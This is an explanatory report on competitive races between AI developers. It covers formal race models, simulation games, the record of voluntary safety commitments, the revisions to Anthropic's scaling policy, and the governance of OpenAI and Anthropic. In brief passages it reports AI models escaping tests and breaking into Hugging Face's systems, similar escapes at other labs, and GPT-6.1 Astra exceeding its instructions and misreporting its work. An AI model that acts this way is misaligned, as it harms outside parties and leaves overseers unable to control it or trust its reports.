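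The model doesn't establish that developers should keep secrets, because its teams choose their safety level only once and so can't use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach. Complete ignorance is also unrealistic now that developers can test one another's released models. Armstrong and colleagues defended assuming it in 2013 because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

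### Races without a single winner

The assumption that one winner takes everything is also doubtful. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argue that a developer in second place can benefit by copying the leader's research, learning from its mistakes and seeing what regulators want. They also suggest that the race may have no end, with developers continually competing to stay ahead. If being first brought little advantage, developers would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

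*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race as a graded contest, in which arriving early improves a company's chance of a large commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. Three companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three.

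| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all, to maximise their joint profit | 69 months | 6% |

Racing companies go too fast for two reasons. Each gains by taking the prize from the others, and each counts only the third of the added danger that falls on itself. These effects multiply, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much profit to justify the same risk. If Gan removes only the contest for the prize, as in the second row, most of the extra risk disappears. If he instead keeps the contest but makes each company count all the danger it causes, the risk falls to 33%.

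The precise figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. But the qualitative finding that a prize only somewhat favouring the fastest company can be enough to cause a dangerous race still holds. Even with a contest half as decisive, the companies finish in about 29 months with a 49% chance of catastrophe.

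*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no final prize. Two firms choose their speed at every moment and earn profits as they go. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur that would end both firms' profits.

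The outcome depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that the firms advance only as fast as safety does. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria. If α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

The gap arises because each firm's progress reduces the other's profit. When both race, each firm's profit grows only at α − β, so a moderate risk is enough to make pacing together more attractive. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm gives up the full α by slowing down, and only a larger risk would justify that. Between these two levels of risk, the firms are in a stag hunt and can get stuck racing even though both prefer to pace together.

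Information helps in this model, unlike in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, because firms have time to respond to what they learn. If firms saw each other's models only when they went on sale, one firm could race in secret for months and build a lead that its rival couldn't close. In most of the middle range, pacing can be sustained only if the delay before firms see each other's progress is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten that delay.

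In their other paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. Slightly faster detection can make matters worse at that level, because waiting to see the rival stop becomes less risky and each firm would rather stop second. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is fast enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore fail to help, even if thorough monitoring would work.

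*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. In the model, additional firms shift the industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. This result weighs against trying to make the industry safer by founding another careful company.

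### Does safety cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues build a trade-off between safety and capability into their scoring rule by subtracting safety from capability. The trade-off is not always so direct, because competition can also reward developers for preventing faults that customers dislike. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, faults that would also have annoyed paying customers. Training on people's judgements began as safety research and made models easier to sell.

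The trade-off is sharper for rare and severe dangers, because customers can't easily check a complex model for them and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, and Askell and colleagues ask why they don't race to the bottom on safety. The most likely reason, they think, is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They doubt that these pressures are as strong for AI. A company may also pass over safety work that would speed up its progress if spending the same money on something else would speed it up more.

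Gan's results suggest that making safety research more productive would reduce the risk of catastrophe only modestly. When he raises its productivity by a quarter, the risk at the original speed falls from 75% to 63%, but the racing companies respond by putting more computing power into capability research, which raises it back to 66%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, still leaves the risk at about 54%. In his model, safety requirements that don't limit speed make companies safer at any given speed, but also more willing to go fast.

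### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate. The first is high trust, meaning a high probability p that the other developer will take care. The other four concern the payoffs in the first table. Shared upside means that both developers do well if both take care, and shared downside means that both do badly if both rush. Low exposure means that a developer loses little if it alone takes care, and low advantage means that it gains little if it alone rushes.

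Of the factors that favor cooperation, shared downside has probably strengthened most in 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," according to Axios. He later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. But other companies suffered the break-in, rather than OpenAI. Such an incident makes cooperation more attractive only if developers expect the next one to hurt them too, either directly or through lawsuits or new rules.

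Slowing down together also has some benefit for developers, who can keep selling the models they already have. Altman told reporters in Washington that slowing down as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest." But the developers' investors have paid for rapid progress, so a slowdown that suits the developers as a group could still cost each of them money.

Exposure is harder to reduce. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing alone. How much a company's position suffers depends heavily on how long it slows down. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and remained one of the leaders. In Gan's model, when a company falls a year behind two evenly matched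 rivals, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to 17%.

Advantage is the worst of the five. Close competitors have the most to gain from speeding up slightly, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all near the front. AI that helps to build its successors could turn a few weeks' lead into a longer one. Axios also reports a fear among American developers and policymakers that a US slowdown would hand the lead to China. That fear alone makes each American company think it would lose more by waiting. A later section covers the evidence on racing between states.

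AI developers only partly trust each other. Hassabis and Amodei have both said publicly that they would slow down if others did, which gives each some evidence of the other's willingness. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. Several AI companies were started because their founders no longer trusted the people running another one.

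If the leaders of AI developers mean what they say about the danger, their situation in 2026 looks more like a stag hunt with too little trust than a pure prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring each developer that the others will hold back would then help a lot. But a developer that privately thinks the risk is small still has an incentive to race whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and its rivals cannot tell from its public statements what it believes. An agreement would therefore need penalties as well as inspections to hold regardless of its members' private beliefs.

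### What happens when people play the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens.

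The company teams generally raced each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, which is another reason to doubt that one winner takes all. Teams usually cooperated only when a government forced them to, by partnering with companies or nationalising them. Even after agreeing to slow down, teams struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

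These games are weak evidence about real companies. The study consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and many players already worked on AI or were training to. Players had no jobs or investments at stake. The sessions are better at revealing moves that a formal model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's AI, than at showing how often companies would make them.

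*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides narrower but cleaner evidence from a controlled experiment. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a private risk. The researchers expected the maximum risk, which they set at 10%, 60% or 90%, to affect people's choices, but the data did not support this. People's general attitude to risk did not explain their choices either. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind explained more.

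If developers behave like this, convincing them that AI is dangerous may not be enough to slow them down, contrary to what the formal models predict. But the players risked only their own winnings. The experiment did not include the risk that turns a race into a stag hunt, a disaster that would hit both sides.

Replacing the human players with AI would make it easier to run many more races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a test of this with frontier language models, in a game where a safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe one moved it 1.5. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, and people varied more. The models are therefore a poor substitute for human players, at least in this game.

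### Companies are not single players

These formal models all treat each developer as a single player with one set of preferences and one choice to make. Real developers contain researchers, managers and investors who want different things. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, signed the petition and compared runaway AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. The models can't represent employees like Gao who ask the government to restrain their own employer.

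Disagreements within a company can push it towards either caution or speed. Staff who might leave for a more careful rival give it a reason not to rush, which is how Amodei's race to the top works, but investors who might move their money to a faster rival give it a reason to be less careful. A chief executive can sincerely want to slow down and still lack the authority to commit the company to it, so rivals have to judge the whole organisation and not just its chief executive.

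A company can also break an agreement by accident. Askell and colleagues point out that managers may spend too little on safety because they fail to foresee the consequences, and that rivals may not be able to tell whether a company is keeping its word. If companies threaten to race after the first breach, one company's mistake could end an agreement that everybody wanted to keep. Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness, so that a single error or misunderstanding does not start a cycle of distrust.

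## Do AI companies keep their voluntary promises?

An agreement to slow down would depend on its members keeping their word. AI companies already have a record on this, because since 2023 they have been making voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to keep.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the companies agreed to do:

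- test models by red-teaming, in which insiders and outsiders try to draw dangerous behaviour out of them
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they tested them
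- do research on risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies meant these promises to last until regulations covered the same issues. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then released. The September text applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The White House set up no system to check whether the companies complied.

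At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, promised more. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the British government, committed each company to publish a safety framework, define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceeded that level. More organisations had signed by February 2025.

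Some developers had been slow to keep an earlier promise. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access in late April 2024.

Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, contain more detailed promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary from the research group GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework by early 2026. In the White House commitments, companies mostly promised to do extra work. In the Seoul commitments and the early frameworks, they also promised to stop in some circumstances, which puts a company at a much greater disadvantage if its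 rivals carry on.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four items: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an item if its own documents gave enough evidence that it had fulfilled it, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and item and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

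The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of 30 items, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%. Half of them made no such models and mostly got the points anyway, but the other half still averaged 83.9%. They did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two of the three items. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Companies also did badly on offering rewards for reporting flaws, averaging 34.4%.

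Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. But the scoring was lenient in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

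A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. If so, part of the score reflects what companies were already doing before they made the promise.

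### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices, including some they never promised. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades.

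The Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index ranked Anthropic first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where a B is worth 3 and a C is worth 2. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company got more than a B− for its safety framework. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from escaping human control, was a D+.

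These grades depend heavily on the graders. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development and keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential. The reviewers chose their own weights and judged companies against what they thought adequate, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D.

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. All four companies once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

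The simplest of the Seoul promises was to publish a safety framework. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, both made this promise. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported in its index that Z.ai had not published a framework, and it advised Mistral to publish a full one.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The promise to pause is the hardest to keep while others race. Anthropic's version is the easiest to follow over time because the company keeps old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. The policy originally sorted models into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each level. In its 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The first version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models"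 when safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The table shows how the promise and its exceptions changed.

| Version | If Anthropic's own safeguards weren't ready | If rivals had weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause scaling or delay deployment | Loosen its own limits only in an extreme emergency |
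| 2.2 (May 2025) | Use interim safeguards, or pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed stricter security | Possibly lower its own required safeguards |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | No general duty to pause, though it may choose to | No duty to delay unless it has a clear lead |

Williams and Freund describe a narrow first exception, for which Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, required only that a rival be about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains in a footnote that if a rival was already creating the danger, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards. If Anthropic did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press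 the US government to regulate. So the promise to pause even if rivals did not had been conditional for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

In February 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic's scaling policy began separating what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stronger safeguards for future models are in the second group. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in December 2026, keeps a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

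If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

In the previous section's terms, Anthropic used to promise to take care regardless of what other developers did, and now promises to take care if they do too. That is a reasonable strategy in a stag hunt, but it works only if developers can see each other's safeguards, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In a close race between secretive companies, neither would apply. If every developer adopted the same policy, each could wait for evidence that the others had gone first.

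Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models had passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower and better studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such ambiguous results persuaded few of them. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness, and some safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

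Williams and Freund also think the old promise gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would mean a very costly pause. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one that nobody would follow. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will drop promises too without adopting the detailed risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

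A separate question is how far Anthropic had misled people about whether its policy was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise and Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader replied on LessWrong that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is also critical, but thinks officially dropping a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later.

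Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before keeping it became difficult. It did not break the promise, since it wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others didn't, had not yet arisen. But anyone who was relying on the promise is left in much the same position as if Anthropic had broken it.

Other developers have made similar changes. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic broadened its own exception, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began allowing the company to adjust safeguards if others release models without them. Companies in a race to the top can copy such exceptions as easily as safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that some of the four companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do, though it does not set out each company's terms. It urges Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing, and its reviewers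 think these shifting commitments have "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Public documents can show whether a company changed its promises, but not how carefully it works. In late September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described a case that neither the White House study nor the AI Safety Index could have detected. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure how advanced the models were and keep them secure.

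The newspaper saw messages from the exchange. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Outside security researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing staff messages, internal code and users' chats with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

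OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company was committed to safety and took every report and concern seriously. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, he also said that staff had dedicated channels for raising concerns and that OpenAI acted at once on flaws reported by outside researchers. He accepted that the company needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its research and was changing how it tested models.

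The account of the exchange itself is credible because reporters read the messages. It is less clear that better monitoring would have prevented the escape. Large companies receive many internal warnings, and newspapers write about the ones that turn out to be right. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI's attitude to security can't be the whole explanation.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, resigned from OpenAI and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), he wrote that the company hurried from one launch to the next without becoming as careful as it needed to be. He wanted AI companies to use several layers of protection, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that a single human mistake doesn't cause a disaster.

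OpenAI ran the tests and published the reports, so it formally did much of what it had promised, but how carefully it tested depended on the deadline. It had the highest score of any company in the White House study, though the five items it missed included empowering its trust and safety teams.

### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have also kept promises that required real work. To meet its policy's third safety level, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025 and has kept them since. Anthropic says the policy forced it to build them sooner, because staff knew a model couldn't launch without them.

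Anthropic made the standard slightly easier in the same month. Version 2.2 no longer required it to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the systems that process them. The company argued that the dangers at that level would come from many users tricking the model rather than from a few employees stealing it.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be true, and few companies publish their own failures at all, but the policy does not constrain Anthropic much if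 the company can miss a deadline and then extend it.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published a list of safety goals it sets for itself, with target dates. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to build an automated system that could get past its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, based on a comparison that Anthropic ran and judged itself.

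The clearest sacrifices AI companies have made are delays that no published promise clearly required. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that the company's framework didn't clearly cover. On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if safety and security work had not gone well enough by January.

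News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson describes a delayed release, as does Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) refers to training. Delaying training would be the greater sacrifice, because a company that delays only the release can still use the model internally. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news.

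These delays don't show that written promises made the companies hold back. Rivals also can't rely on a delay that a company chose alone and can end at any time.

### From voluntary promise to law

Voluntary promises can also give lawmakers something to copy. Anthropic hoped for this from the start, and cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples. All three require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as the leading companies were already doing. Williams and Freund, who don't work for Anthropic, agree that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for these rules.

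This is a good argument for promises that companies can carry out before anyone knows what a sensible law would look like. Legislators can point to a working example, and companies can't easily call a rule unworkable if they already follow it. The law then stops them from dropping the practice when it becomes inconvenient. Enforcement may already be improving the frameworks, since the Future of Life Institute found that five companies published fuller ones as American and European deadlines approached.

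But by Anthropic's description, lawmakers mostly copied the duty to publish rather than the duty to pause when safeguards aren't ready. Companies had meanwhile started to drop the duty to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the AI Safety Index as a sign that the voluntary system began to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

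### Which promises held

The leading developers have mostly kept promises to publish documents such as frameworks, test results and descriptions of what their models can do. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, and publishing one takes little effort, but some companies with weaker records still failed to do it. Companies have kept promises to build a particular safeguard where they knew how to build it and had the resources to do so alone, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

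The four companies that the Future of Life Institute named backed away from promises to stop even if their rivals didn't, and they did so before they would have had to stop. Anthropic's reason was that its rivals might carry on, as the formal models of racing would predict. Companies also backed away from their bans on military use once they saw customers there. Outsiders can't say much about whether companies keep their promises to share information with governments, guard model weights or listen to safety staff, because the evidence stays inside the companies. The emails from OpenAI suggest that companies are least likely to keep those promises when a launch date is close.

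Better wording would help only a little, because a company can usually rewrite its own voluntary promises. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but the rivals, customers and governments that relied on the old version have no say in the change.

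## Can a company's own structure hold it to its mission?

A promise that management can rewrite is weaker than one that somebody else can enforce, so some founders of AI companies have tried to build restraint into the company itself. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Nearly everyone in that chain gains when profits rise. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave power over the directors to people who are not supposed to gain, so that someone can refuse a profitable but dangerous step. They used three legal devices:

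- Nonprofit control means that a charity, which has no owners, chooses the directors of a business that does have owners.
- A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.
- A purpose trust holds property, here a special share, to advance an aim instead of to enrich particular people.

Being a public benefit corporation does little by itself to hold a company to its mission. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains, the form protects directors from investor lawsuits when they put AI safety ahead of shareholder value, but it hardly forces them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is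 less. People endangered by the company's models have no such right. Much therefore depends on who picks the directors.

### OpenAI's board and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI was a pure nonprofit until 2019. By then its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for enough computing power, so they set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

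The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members, so investors could not vote it out. It could dismiss the chief executive, and it could declare that OpenAI had built AGI, which would put the new technology outside Microsoft's licence. On paper, nobody inside the company or among its investors could overrule the board.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and notes that most of the directors who had removed him then left. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to quit, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The firing had also put at risk a deal in which many of them were about to sell their shares at a high price.

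No court or shareholder vote reversed the board's decision. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman throughout, but if they had stood by their decision, they might have been left in control of a company with hardly any researchers.

This was a poor test of a veto on safety grounds, though. A law firm later reviewed the firing and concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave little explanation for their decision. If they had shown the staff an alarming test result, more employees might have sided with them.

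### The recapitalisation of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October. She had standing because Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan.

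A year later the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation and the caps on profit disappeared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control while holding only about 26% of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The two attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

- Only the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
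- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all of its board meetings.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create new shares that carry votes for directors.

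The rule on safety and security is stricter than the usual duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, who balance several interests. It covers cases in which a dangerous model might also be profitable.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the nonprofit's board give up the special shares that carry its control. The board must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. The others can sit on both boards and supervise themselves, although California requires them to take annual training on where their duties lie.

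Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 could count as an exception, but it was reversed after four days. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions from OpenAI and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

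The committee's power to halt releases deserves the most attention. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but public accounts credit its researchers and managers with the decision, so it is unclear whether the committee played any part. A committee that never overrules management may be working well in private or agreeing to everything.

Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, tried to undo the change in court. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the arrangement in place, with the two attorneys general as its main outside enforcers.

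### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust two months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company. At first they could elect one of five directors. That number would rise in steps to three, a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

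A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, as the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large the majority had to be. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) was still asking the company to publish the agreement in October 2026.

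Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out a new division of power. The table combines the prospectus's description with Lichtenberg's fuller account in Fortune, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Who votes | What they decide | When the power ends |
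|---|---|---|
| The trust, through one Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No expiry date |
| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors | When fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Employees, through Class E shares | Certain limited matters only | Not fixed to a date |
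| The public, through Class A shares | At most 49.9% of the vote on most other matters | No expiry date |

Any four of the seven founders can therefore settle most shareholder votes, and if only three remained, two could. When the founders have no majority among themselves, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' voting power, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their own shares and keep control.

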